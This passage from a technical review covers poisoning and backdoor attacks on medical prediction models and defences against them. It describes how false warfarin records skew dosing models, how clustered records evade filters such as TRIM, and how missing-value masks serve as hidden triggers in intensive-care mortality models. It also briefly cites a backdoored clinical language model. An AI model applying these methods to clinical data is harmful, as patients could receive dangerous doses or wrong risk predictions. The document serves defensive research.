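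The intervals are always valid but often too wide. Suppose a network has two hidden units that both depend on a change $d$ in blood pressure, between −15 and 15 mmHg:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2+0.04d),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,1+0.04d),\qquad z=h_1-h_2$$

The interval for $h_1$ runs from 1.4 to 2.6 and that for $h_2$ from 0.4 to 1.6, so the interval for $z$ runs from −0.2 to 2.2 and the certificate fails. The true value of $z$ is always 1, because the changes in $h_1$ and $h_2$ cancel out. Interval propagation gives a wider interval because it allows the two units to reach opposite extremes at the same time.

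Erdemir and colleagues used a related but tighter method, based on linear programming, that accounts for some of these connections. They tried to certify 1,000 spam accounts.

| Training | Certified against one bound | Certified against Mahalanobis limits |
|---|---|---|
| One bound | 34.7% | 80.2% |
| Separate limits | 43.0% | 81.3% |

The two columns report guarantees against different sets of alterations, and the set on the right is easier to certify against. Its higher figures therefore don't show that separate limits certify better, although the researchers read them that way. The effect of training can be seen only within a column, and it is 8 points on the left and 1 on the right. Certificates with correlation-based limits also succeeded more often than those with one bound, which is odd because that rule, as defined, gives every feature at least as much room as the single bound at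 the same $\varepsilon$ and so should certify fewer accounts. The researchers presumably rescaled the limits for this test.

A developer can also calculate how far each feature could move before the guarantee fails. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a way to do this for a model that has already been trained. For one image of a handwritten digit and an adversarially trained model, the largest bound the method could certify was 0.057 when every pixel had the same bound, while separate bounds averaged 0.146. For a medical record, such a method would produce a guaranteed margin for each feature, such as 2 kg for weight and 9 mmHg for blood pressure. A clinician could compare these margins with the changes that staff would question. Nobody seems to have tried this with patient records.

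### Certificates for poisoned training data

A poisoning attack changes the model itself, so a certificate must cover every model that the altered data could have produced. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this by keeping an interval for each model parameter throughout training. At every step, the method calculates the lowest and highest gradient that any permitted poisoning could cause and uses them to update the ends of the interval.

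Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the gradient could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the parameter ends the step between 0.46 and 0.48. At the next step, uncertainty about the parameter adds to uncertainty about the data, so the gradient might lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and the parameter's interval widens to 0.41 to 0.47. After training, a prediction is certified if every combination of parameters within the final intervals gives the same answer. The guarantee holds for any poisoning within the stated set, whether or not the attack method is already known.

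The intervals widen quickly. The calculation picks the worst poisoned records separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker would have to use one set of records for all of them. To get useful guarantees, developers often have to train with larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The limit on the number of poisoned records applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset.

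In the medical test, Sosnin and colleagues first trained a model to separate normal retinal scans from abnormal ones without any examples of drusen, which are deposits under the retina. They then added drusen scans that an attacker might have poisoned, 3,000 in each batch of 6,000. If the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.02 in about 500 scans per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original model, so the certificate could no longer show that the new data had helped. If the attacker could only change labels, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that level at about 600 scans.

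These figures apply only to images, but the interval arithmetic would work equally well on a table with a separate limit for each feature. On images of handwritten digits with altered labels, an older approach gave better guarantees in every setting tested. It divides the data among 3,000 models and combines their predictions by vote, which takes 3,000 times the storage.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness by writing the poisoning, the training and the final test as one optimisation problem. A solver then finds the most damaging poisoning exactly. In one version, the attacker replaces up to $n$ training records with any others whose features satisfy $L_j\le\tilde x_j\le U_j$. This range limit suits invented patients, and the paper mentions physical measurements as data with natural bounds.

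Their formulation also allows rules that multiply two values. It could therefore include the formula for body mass index, with height squared as an extra variable, which the linear rules for the intensive care data could not express. So far, the method gives exact certificates only for small linear models, and each certificate covers only one starting point and one order of the training records.

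### Limits based on cost and gain

Kireev and colleagues limit alterations by their total cost to the attacker. They object to separate limits for each feature because these don't restrict that total. If an attacker may change each of 20 features slightly, separate limits also allow changing all 20 at once, even though doing so could cost far more than the result is worth.

The linear model makes the disagreement precise. If changing feature $j$ costs $k_j$ per unit and the attacker has a budget $B$, the worst shift is

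$$B\,\max_j\frac{|w_j|}{k_j}$$

because the attacker spends everything on the feature that moves the score most per dollar. Suppose the whole budget would buy either 3 kg of weight or 15 mmHg of pressure. The worst shift for the clinic's model is then 0.30, compared with 0.39 when the attacker can use both limits in full.

The method also subtracts the attacker's cost from the gain, since a fraudster won't spend $100 to earn $50. In training, each record gets its own limit, which is wider where a successful attack would pay more. On home loan applications, this training cut the attack success rate by 40 percent without loss of accuracy, even when it protected only against attackers who wanted a profit of at least $1 million. Training with the same limit for every applicant did little against attackers who seek profit, and at one setting it increased their profit.

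Kireev and colleagues suggest that the risk of detection could count against the gain. This brings their view closer to plausibility limits, because an implausible code is more likely to be detected. Suppose a false diagnosis code earns a health plan $3,000, costs $100 in staff time and carries a penalty of $50,000 if an auditor finds it. With a 2 percent chance of detection, the expected profit is $1,900. With a 6 percent chance, the plan can expect to lose $100.

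The approach suits billing, where a hospital or insurer can estimate all of these amounts. When an insider wants one particular patient to look healthy, nobody can estimate how much money success is worth, so limits based on which changes staff or software would flag make more sense.

### Training on unrealistic records

Realistic alterations take longer to generate than unrealistic ones, so developers would like to know whether training on unrealistic ones protects a model well enough. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in three fields in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Training on unrealistic records protected the model effectively for botnet traffic, where the realistic attack obeys rules about network features. It helped only a little for text, and it didn't help for malware however many unrealistic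 examples they used.

They explain the difference by comparing the direction and aggressiveness of the unrealistic and realistic changes. Training helped where the two kinds of change were similar in both respects. They define aggressiveness as the distance an attack moves a record, divided by the distance to the nearest real record that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. In the malware case, the unrealistic attack moved files in different directions from the realistic one, and much less far.

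The malware result seems to conflict with that of Erdemir and colleagues, who also trained with a single unrealistic limit but raised the share of altered Windows files caught from 73 to about 90 percent. However, their attacks were different and mostly added bytes to a file. Whether training with an unrealistic limit helps seems to depend on the particular attack as much as on the field.

Medical tables resemble botnet traffic more than malware because their features follow rules that a developer can write down. This offers some hope that training on faster, less realistic attacks would help, but it could fail as in the two-feature example, where training against changes in age does not protect against changes in blood pressure. The time saved would also be modest. The realistic botnet attack took 0.95 seconds per example, about eight times as long as the faster one, whereas the realistic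 malware attack took more than 22,000 times as long. A hospital could first generate a few hundred realistic alterations and check whether the faster attack changes records in the same direction.

### Limits that are too tight or too loose

A model trained against small changes may have almost no protection against slightly larger ones. The appendix to *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* gives an example from the spam data. The table shows the share of altered accounts caught when the attacker uses projected gradient descent with different bounds.

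| Training | Average size of training changes | Attack 0.1 | Attack 0.3 | Attack 0.5 | Attack 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bound | 0.1 | 90.6% | 83.9% | 16.6% | 14.8% |
| Separate limits | 0.1 | 92.8% | 88.2% | 35.0% | 21.4% |
| One bound | 0.3 | 92.6% | 89.1% | 30.5% | 20.9% |
| Separate limits | 0.3 | 93.2% | 91.0% | 61.8% | 46.3% |
| One bound | 0.5 | 92.9% | 91.4% | 88.0% | 86.5% |
| Separate limits | 0.5 | 93.3% | 91.5% | 89.5% | 87.7% |

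When trained with a limit of 0.3, the single-bound model caught 89 percent of accounts altered by up to 0.3 but only 31 percent of those altered by up to 0.5. Separate limits reduced this drop but didn't remove it. A developer who tested the model only at the training limit would miss the drop, but could easily find it by attacking the finished model at several wider limits.

Wider limits reduce accuracy. In another test on the spam data, the single-bound model's accuracy on unaltered accounts fell from 91.6 to 86.0 percent as the average training change grew from 0.1 to 1.5. The wider limits improved protection in that test, but they don't always. On Windows malware, the single-bound model caught 90.2 percent of altered files when the size of the training change was 18, but only 88.4 percent when it was 25.

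A simple example shows why accuracy suffers. Suppose patients who need treatment have a systolic pressure of 145 mmHg and those who don't have 125 mmHg. The midpoint is 135, so each group is 10 mmHg from it. If the permitted change is 5 mmHg, a model can still separate the groups. If it is 15 mmHg, an attacker can move either group past the midpoint, and a linear model does best in the worst case by giving blood pressure no weight.

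The developer could have got the same result by deleting the column. Kireev and colleagues use this as a test of any defence. They set every feature the attacker can change to zero, which makes the model immune, and compare its accuracy with that of the defended model. For Twitter bots, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5 to 77.3 percent, so there was little point in adversarial training. For card fraud, it lowered accuracy from 75.5 to 68.5 percent. Even so, training against the largest attack budget they tried, $30, lowered accuracy so much that deleting the features was the better choice.

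A model that ignores blood pressure may be the right choice if people in the hospital can change a reading by 15 mmHg unnoticed. But if a nurse would question any change above 5 mmHg, the hospital has given up a useful measurement to prevent an attack that would have failed anyway.

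## Warfarin dosing: poisoned training records that stay within range

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and the right dose varies widely between patients. Too much causes bleeding, and too little allows dangerous clots. Doctors monitor the effect with the international normalised ratio (INR), which measures how long blood takes to clot, and aim for a value between 2 and 3 in most patients.

A model can suggest a starting dose of warfarin. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009) describes a formula that the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium built from the records of 4,043 patients. According to *Height, VKORC1 1173, and CYP2C9 Genotypes Determine Warfarin Dose for Pediatric Patients*, its inputs include age, height, weight, race, use of certain other drugs, and variants of two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1. *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution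 and its progress* reports that dosing formulas that use genetic data are often linear regressions.

*Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose* (2008) reports that each copy of one VKORC1 variant lowers the required dose by 28 percent, and each copy of one CYP2C9 variant lowers it by 33 percent. A patient who would otherwise need 40 mg a week needs only about 14 mg with two copies of the first variant and one of the second. Genes and the other known factors still explain only about half of the variation in dose, according to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*.

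Researchers often count a predicted dose as acceptable if it is within 20 percent of the dose the patient turned out to need. The Sanger Institute's *Could Genetics Improve Warfarin Dosing?* (2009) shows that, by this measure, a fixed dose of 35 mg a week is unacceptable for every patient who needs at most 21 mg or at least 49 mg.

The consortium pooled data on more than 5,700 patients from 22 research groups in 11 countries. Anyone who prepared records for one of those groups could have added false ones. Change limits don't apply to invented patients, so only ranges and consistency rules can restrict what the attacker writes.

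Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues had already shown that poisoning works on health data in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2015), which tested attacks on six learning algorithms and five healthcare datasets. Their method also worked, though less well, for attackers who knew only summary statistics of the training data, and in some cases for attackers with no access to it. Their proposed defence monitors a model's accuracy for unexpected changes, which requires some records that the attacker hasn't altered.

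### Two problems, one inside the other

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, applied poisoning to the warfarin data. Write $D$ for the real training records and $D_p$ for the false ones. The developer, who can't tell them apart, fits a model to both:

$$\theta^*(D_p)=\arg\min_\theta L(D\cup D_p,\theta)$$

The attacker chooses the false records that make the resulting model as wrong as possible on a set of clean records $D'$:

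$$\max_{D_p}\ \text{MSE}\big(D',\theta^*(D_p)\big)\quad\text{with every value in } D_p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and true doses. Jagielski and colleagues scaled the features and the dose so that 0 is the lowest value in the data and 1 is the highest. The condition on the right therefore limits values to the range found in the data, and it is the attack's only plausibility limit.

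Every change to a false record also changes the model that the developer will fit. For linear regression, the attacker can calculate this effect exactly. They start with copies of real records and move each dose to the opposite end of the scale, so that 0.2 becomes 0.8 or 1. Then they adjust the false records one at a time in the direction that increases the model's error, clip any value that leaves the range, refit the model and repeat.

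Jagielski and colleagues used data from 1,400 patients with an INR between 2 and 3 and trained their models on a third of it. They tested several kinds of linear regression, including ridge and LASSO, which both penalise large weights. The table gives the results when false records made up 20 percent of the training data.

| Share of patients | Ridge: dose changed by at least | LASSO: dose changed by at least |
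|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.5% | 37.2% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 151.0% | 139.3% |
| 25% | 274.2% | 224.1% |
| 10% | 459.6% | 358.9% |

The paper's text describes some of these figures as averages and gives 359 percent as the maximum for the last row, although the ridge figure there is 460. It also reports, without naming the model, that with 8 percent false records the dose changed by 75 percent for half of the patients.

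The table shows the size of each change but not its direction. A dose can't fall by more than 100 percent, so changes larger than that are presumably increases. For a patient on the median dose of 30 mg a week, an increase of 139 percent would raise the dose to about 72 mg. A clinic would surely stop using a model that more than doubled the dose for half of its patients, so these results are better read as a measure of how much poisoned records can change the model's doses than as a forecast of harm.

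The attacker doesn't need the real training data. When Jagielski and colleagues prepared the false records using other patients from the same source, the error on the warfarin data was 9 percent higher for LASSO and 30 percent higher for ridge than when they used the actual training records.

### Corner points

A much faster attack draws random records with the same averages and correlations as the real data, rounds every feature to 0 or 1, and gives each record the lowest or highest dose, whichever is further from the model's prediction. Against ridge regression on the warfarin data, it did about as much damage as the slower attack.

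A record with every value at 0 or 1 is a corner point. With two features, the range limits form a rectangle and the corner points are its four corners. Suppose the patients in a dataset are between 1.30 and 2.00 m tall and weigh between 35 and 200 kg:

| Height | Weight | Body mass index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 m | 35 kg | 20.7 |
| 2.00 m | 200 kg | 50.0 |
| 2.00 m | 35 kg | 8.8 |
| 1.30 m | 200 kg | 118.3 |

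All four records are within the limits for height and weight, but the last two are unlikely to describe real patients. Their body mass indexes fall outside even the loose range of 12 to 70 that Lee and colleagues used for Floridians with diabetes.

The warfarin data have a separate yes-or-no column for each race and each version of a gene. If the attacker rounds each column independently, a patient may have two incompatible results for the same gene, or none.

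Corner points are effective because a record far from the average has more influence on a regression line. Suppose a model predicts dose from weight alone, using $n$ real records with average weight $\bar x$. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared differences from that average. A false record with weight $x_0$ and a dose $e$ above the line changes the slope by

$$\frac{e\,(x_0-\bar x)}{S\,(1+1/n)+(x_0-\bar x)^2}$$

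For 100 patients with an average weight of 80 kg and a standard deviation of 20 kg, $S$, the sum of squared deviations from the average weight, is 40,000. Adding a false record with a weight of 90 kg and a dose 60 mg above the fitted line raises the slope by 0.015 mg per kilogram. At 160 kg, the same excess dose raises it by 0.103, about seven times as much. If the slope fitted to the 100 real records is 0.2, the false record at 160 kg increases it by about half.

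Jagielski and colleagues describe their false records as similar in distribution to the real ones, so they expected ordinary outlier filters to miss them. This is doubtful for the fast attack. Its records have realistic correlations before rounding, but afterwards every false patient is either the tallest or the shortest in the data.

*Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) later added a consistency rule that each false record must belong to exactly one category of each categorical feature. The study used health-care data from the same repository, with 3 numeric and 38 categorical features. For each false record, the method compares choosing every category that raises the prediction with choosing every category that lowers it, and keeps the more damaging option. The result is still a kind of corner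 point, such as a patient with every dose-raising trait.

With all the features included, this attack raised the model's error on its training data by 0.9 to 4.2 percent over an earlier attack that changed only the numeric features. The earlier attack already obeyed the rule because it kept the categories of the real patients it had copied. An attacker can therefore obey the rule and still do almost as much damage, so the rule offers little protection.

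Poisoning attacks on diagnostic models have the same weakness. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, poisoned eight datasets, including one of breast cancer biopsies. Adding false records equal to 5 percent of the real ones lowered accuracy on the biopsies by 1.4 percentage points, and adding 20 percent lowered it by 9.9. The biopsy features are whole-number scores from 1 to 10, but the attacker could enter fractional values such as 3.7. Costa and colleagues point out that the best possible attack without restrictions such as whole-number scores sets an upper bound on what a realistic attacker could achieve. This follows from the inequality in the first section. The 9.9-point drop is not such a bound, however, because their search was not guaranteed to find the best attack.

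### Changing only the recorded dose

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) presents a simpler attack that doesn't create impossible patients. The attacker knows nothing about the model and has only a smaller set of similar records. They copy the records whose dose can move furthest within the accepted range, then change the dose in each copy to the opposite end of that range. Each copy keeps the real patient's age, height, weight and genes.

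No limit on weight, however tight, can stop this attack, because the attacker never changes the weight. The body mass index still matches the height and weight, and the genes are compatible. Any filter that checks only the features will accept the record, since it describes a real person.

Müller and colleagues falsified 2 percent of the warfarin records, probably about 66. They chose that figure because each of the dataset's 59 contributors supplied 1.7 percent of it on average. The 22 research groups supplied an average of 4.5 percent each, so if a whole group of average size were dishonest, it could add more than twice as many false records as they tested.

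The errors below are average absolute differences between predicted and true doses, apparently in milligrams per week. The last column gives the relative drop in the number of patients whose predicted dose is acceptable.

| Model | Error, clean data | Error, 2% false records | Fall in acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 21.3% |
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22.3% |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 22.3% |
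| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 21.1% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11.4% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 14.1% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | −1.1% |
| Median | 8.49 | 11.07 | 21.1% |

If 40 of every 100 patients had an acceptable prediction before the attack, a fall of 21 percent would leave about 32. This effect is much smaller than the doubled doses in the earlier study, but it is more worrying because an extra error of 2.6 mg a week could easily be mistaken for the normal error of a formula that explains only half of the variation.

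The attack may also do the most harm to the patients least able to tolerate a dosing error. If the highest dose in the data is far above the usual ones, the doses that can be changed most while staying within range belong mainly to patients on very low doses. The false copies would then train the model to predict high doses for people who are unusually sensitive to warfarin. Müller and colleagues did not report errors separately for such patients.

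Copying real features also helps the attacker against models that can fit curves. The fast corner-point attack failed against these models. Even with 10 percent false records, a neural network's error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055 on the scaled data. Müller and colleagues explain that hardly any real patients are near the corners, so a flexible model can fit the false records there without changing its predictions elsewhere. The model can't do this when a false record has the same features as a real one but a different dose.

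### Limits on the outcome

The attack must respect one limit, the accepted range of doses. Müller and colleagues include it because an absurd dose would attract attention. This limit applies to the outcome the model learns to predict, and it works differently from a limit on a feature.

In an ordinary linear regression, the average prediction for the training records equals the average recorded dose. If the true average is 35 mg a week and 2 percent of the records have a false dose $M$, the average prediction rises by about $0.02\,(M-35)$ mg a week.

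| Highest accepted dose | Rise in the average prediction |
|---|---|
| 70 mg a week | 0.7 mg |
| 100 mg a week | 1.3 mg |
| 200 mg a week | 3.3 mg |
| 300 mg a week | 5.3 mg |

Lowering the dose ceiling from 200 to 100 mg cuts the shift by 60 percent, whereas halving every range limit on the features would make no difference to an attacker who copies real patients. But some patients need high doses, and a model trained without their records will underestimate what they need, putting them at risk of clots.

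A better rule would compare the dose with the rest of the record. For the patient whose genes imply a need of about 14 mg, a dose of 100 mg is suspicious, though it might be right for another patient. The limit can't be very tight, because real doses vary widely around the predicted dose.

Limiting the total change to the outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) reports a regression experiment in which the attacker could change the training outcomes by no more than 3 percent of their overall size. The error on clean validation data still more than doubled, from 8.48.

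### Why Huber regression held up

Ordinary regression squares each error, so a record that is wildly wrong pulls much harder on the model than one that is slightly wrong. Huber regression squares only the small errors. Beyond a threshold $k$, the penalty grows in a straight line and the pull stops increasing. A record with error $r$ pulls on the weight of feature $j$ in proportion to

$$\psi(r)\,x_j,\qquad \psi(r)=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r|\le k\\ k\,\mathrm{sgn}(r) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

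In Huber regression, a false dose of 200 mg affects the fit no more than one just past the threshold, which is why the attack raised the error only from 8.40 to 8.46.

Jagielski and colleagues got the opposite result with their own attack. On house prices, Huber regression had 3.28 times the error of an undefended ridge model. This may be because the formula caps the influence of the error $r$ but not that of the feature $x_j$, and their attacker could change the features as well as the outcome. They also used more false records, so the features may not fully explain the result. Limits on features may still be useful, since a defence that copes with false doses could need them to keep the attacker away from the corners.

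### TRIM and the number of false records

The defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed, TRIM, discards the records that fit worst. It assumes that the developer knows how many false records there are. With 100 real and 20 false records, it works as follows:

1. Fit a model to 100 records chosen at random from the 120.
2. Calculate the error of that model on all 120, and keep the 100 with the smallest errors.
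3. Fit a new model to those 100, and repeat until the error stops falling.

TRIM in effect enforces a consistency rule between the dose and all the features together, while learning that rule from the data. For both ridge and LASSO, its error was within 1 percent of the clean model's on all three datasets tested. It took 0.02 seconds on the warfarin data.

They also proved a guarantee, which is easiest to follow for regression without a penalty on the weights. Suppose TRIM finds the best choice of 100 records. Its model's total error on them can't exceed the clean model's total error on the 100 real records, because TRIM could have chosen those. At least 80 of the chosen records are real, so the average error of TRIM's model on these 80 is at most 100/80, or 1.25 times, the clean model's average.

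The guarantee doesn't cover the other 20 real patients. They could be those with unusual needs, whose correct doses are far from the model's predictions. TRIM also doesn't always find the best choice, though the experiments suggest it usually comes close. Those experiments used Jagielski and colleagues' own attacks, and *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) reports an attack that causes larger errors in linear regression with the same share of false records.

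Müller and colleagues object that a developer never knows how many records are false and may not know whether any are. When they gave TRIM too low an estimate, it left false records in the data. Too high an estimate made it remove real patients' records, and the error rose again.

Their alternative, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of estimates of the share of false records and measures the error on the records that remain after each run. This error falls sharply as TRIM discards false records and hardly falls any further once they are gone. In the warfarin data, where 4 percent of the records were false, the error dropped almost to zero when the estimate reached 4 percent.

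The published rule selects the first estimate at which the error falls by less than 0.001 from the previous estimate. Suppose the errors are 0.020, 0.010, 0.0010 and 0.0008 for estimates of 0, 2, 4 and 6 percent. The rule selects 6 percent, one step higher than necessary. It also can't select zero, because there is no earlier estimate to compare it with, so it would remove a few real patients from a clean dataset.

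This seems to have done little harm in practice. On the warfarin data with 2 percent false records, iTrim lowered the median error from 11.07 to 8.51, almost the same as the 8.49 on clean data. The median drop in acceptable doses shrank from 21 percent to zero. Support vector regression did worst, with 2.9 percent fewer acceptable doses than on clean data.

iTrim depends on a visible break in the errors, and an attacker who moves every dose to the far end of the range makes that break as large as possible. An attacker who knew about iTrim could choose less extreme doses, which would make the break harder to see but reduce the damage each false record does.

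### Poisoning designed to pass the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested attackers who plan for the filters that screen training data. These attackers search for the most damaging false records that pass every filter and also obey rules such as whole-number word counts. The filters had stopped every older attack the researchers tried. With 3 percent false records, the new attacks raised the error rate from 3 to 24 percent for a spam detector and from 12 to 29 percent for a model that classifies film reviews.

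The method includes placing many false records close together, so a filter that looks for isolated records finds near neighbours for each one. This also helps against filters such as TRIM, which discard records with large errors, because a group of similar false records can shift the model until it fits them well. A similar attack on warfarin dosing would add a cluster of similar invented patients, all recorded as needing the same wrong dose, though nobody in these studies tried it. The certificates in the previous section would cover such an attack if it stayed within their stated limits.

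The attacks so far damage predictions in general, but an attacker may instead want a wrong decision about one person, without using a trigger. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how few training labels an attacker would have to change before a linear model could give a chosen person the wrong answer. The features stay fixed, as in the warfarin attack, so limits on features again don't apply.

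They proved that finding the exact number is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset. They calculated a lower and an upper bound instead. For the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solved each part exactly and added up the answers. For the upper bound, they added many copies of the target person with the wrong label, trained a model, and counted how many of the original labels differed from the model's predictions.

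Across 15 datasets, none of them medical, the average upper bound on the number of label changes needed to alter a prediction ranged from about 1 to 31 percent of the training labels. Changing two of more than a thousand labels was enough to make a model classify one handwritten zero as a four. The lower bounds were often close to zero, so for many people the true number could be anywhere in a wide interval.

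A high number doesn't necessarily mean that a hospital's data are safe. The definition requires the model to match every label after the changes, so it also counts labels that the model would have got wrong anyway. Suppose the best linear model already gets 300 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong, and the attacker needs five more changes. The measure would be 305, even though five changes might be enough in practice. Medical data nearly always contain such mismatches, so it would be more useful to subtract the labels that the model already gets wrong.

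## Hidden triggers in intensive care records

False warfarin records made a dosing model worse for patients in general, so a hospital could have noticed the problem by testing the model on trustworthy records. A backdoored model would pass the same test, because it predicts normally until a record carries the trigger. Two studies planted backdoors in models that predict deaths in intensive care. The trigger in one was a change to the recorded values of patients' vital signs, and in the other it was a change to which vital signs the record contained.

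Both studies used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The models' input was 17 clinical variables, such as blood pressure and coma scores, for each of a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. This makes a grid of 816 cells. On average, 57 percent of them are empty, because staff in an emergency don't measure everything every hour.

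### A trigger in the vital signs

Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, poisoned 1 to 5 percent of the training records from a set of 21,139 patients. They tried to make three models predict death for patients who survived: a logistic regression, a simple neural network and an LSTM, which is a network that reads the hourly data in order. A trigger of size 2 worked on 97 to 100 percent of the records that carried it.

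The size is a Mahalanobis distance, as in the diabetes experiments. Here, though, it accounts for how each variable's readings at different hours vary together, and it treats the 17 variables separately.

This choice allows some large changes and forbids some small ones. Suppose heart rate has a standard deviation of 15 beats a minute and any two of a patient's 48 readings have a correlation of 0.8. If an attacker changes every reading by $a$ standard deviations, the distance is

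$$D_{\text{steady}}=a\sqrt{\frac{48}{1+47\times0.8}}\approx1.1\,a,\qquad D_{\text{alternating}}=a\sqrt{\frac{48}{1-0.8}}\approx15.5\,a$$

The first formula applies if all the readings rise together, and the second if they rise and fall in turn. An attacker who uses the whole distance of 2 on heart rate can raise every reading by 27 beats a minute, but can alternately raise and lower the readings by only 2. Ordinary straight-line distance would be the same for both patterns if each reading changed by the same amount.

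Allowing a steady rise makes sense if the aim is a believable chart, since a heart rate that zigzags every hour looks like a fault. The rise would also pass a check that compares each reading with the one before, because the whole series moves without a jump. But a nurse who had taken the patient's pulse would know that an error of 27 beats a minute was large. And because the measure ignores relations between variables, it wouldn't stop an attacker from lowering the systolic pressure and raising the diastolic until the two crossed.

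The attacker changed only readings that staff had taken, not empty cells. Joe, Mehra and colleagues also tried a less realistic version that altered every cell, and it succeeded more often. They suspected that where the attack was weaker, only the changes near the end of the 48 hours had much effect.

### A trigger in the empty cells

Most models can't process an empty cell, so software fills it with the patient's previous reading or, if there is none, a default such as 59 for diastolic pressure. Developers often also give the model a mask, a second grid that marks each cell as measured (1) or filled in (0). The mask can improve predictions because staff decide what to measure partly by how ill they think the patient is.

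In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used the mask, which marks the missing values, as the trigger. Limits on values can't stop this. Suppose staff recorded a patient's diastolic pressure as 62 at hour 10 and recorded nothing at hour 11. A limit on values would restrict changes to the 62, but not changes to which hours are marked as missing.

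| Version of the record | Entry at hour 11 | Value the model reads | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Empty | 62 | 0 |
| Altered | 62 | 62 | 1 |

The altered record would satisfy a change limit of zero, because the value given to the model hasn't changed. Deleting a reading is nearly as safe for the attacker, since the software usually replaces it with another of the patient's own readings, which is within range. The limits in the earlier sections restrict how far a value may change, but they don't cover whether anybody took the measurement.

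A permitted set for such a model therefore needs a limit on the mask as well. With $m$ for the true mask and $m'$ for the altered one, the simplest version counts the cells that change status:

$$\sum_j |m'_j-m_j|\le k$$

This limit could restrict the attack severely. Suppose the trigger and a patient's own mask each mark 43 percent of the 816 cells as measured, and 80 percent of those cells are the same in both. The attacker would then have to delete about 70 readings and invent about 70 others. Software could make these changes instantly, but a clerk typing them in would be unlikely to finish unnoticed.

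Joe, Park and colleagues attacked a linear model, a simple neural network and two networks that process the hours in order. They report a 98.5 percent success rate with 1 percent of the training records poisoned. Against the linear model, poisoning 0.4 percent was enough for 98 percent success, whereas the earlier trigger, in the vital signs, needed 3 percent. They explain that the earlier trigger varied between records because it could change only the cells that staff had filled in, while a fixed mask is easy for a model to learn.

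An attacker could also aim the backdoor at a group of patients. One experiment targeted everyone who weighed more than 80 kg. When the trigger was meant to make the models predict death, all four ranked these patients by risk worse than random guessing would. Two of the four also did so when the trigger was meant to make them predict survival.

Joe, Park and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is hard to carry out against a model that doesn't use a mask. A developer could leave the mask out, but would lose whatever the mask added to the predictions.

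### How the researchers judged whether anyone would notice

Neither study reports that a clinician looked at the altered records. The 2021 team relied on plots of the altered data and on the models' accuracy on clean records. The 2022 team concluded that manual inspection was very unlikely to find their triggers, but their evidence is statistical.

A variational autoencoder trained on real masks generated each trigger. Resemblance between masks was measured against two thresholds, set so that half of the pairs of real masks exceeded the first and three quarters exceeded the second. Among pairs of one real and one generated mask, 45 percent exceeded the first and 81 percent exceeded the second. A generated mask therefore resembles a real one about as much as two real ones resemble each other, which is good evidence that a single altered record would not stand out.

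It is poor evidence about the training data as a whole. In each run, the poisoned records seem to have shared one mask. Two real patients would hardly ever have the same mask across 816 cells unless their records were almost empty, so a program that counted identical masks could find the poisoned group at once.

The models showed little sign of the backdoors on clean records. The usual score for ranking patients by risk, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.01 on average, and the predicted probabilities shifted by at most 0.04. The exception was a backdoor that hid deaths, created by poisoning 5 percent of the training records. Only 13.5 percent of the training patients had died, so this attack relabelled more than a third of the deaths as survivals, and the models got worse at recognising the remaining deaths.

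The direction in which the trigger changes a prediction may matter less at lower poisoning rates. *BadCLM* (2024) reports a 90.3 percent success rate for a backdoor in a language model that predicts hospital deaths from text, whether the trigger changed predictions from death to survival or the reverse.

### Trigger values inside and outside the normal range

A range limit does affect triggers made of values, as Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) show in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*. They compared triggers outside the range of the real data with triggers inside it, using non-medical data on forests, particle physics, loans and astronomy.

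| Trigger | Share of training records poisoned for nearly 100% success |
|---|---|
| One value 10% beyond the observed range | Usually well below 1% |
| Three values at the lowest or highest observed | At most 0.4%, with one exception |
| Three values at the most common observed | Up to 3% in most cases |

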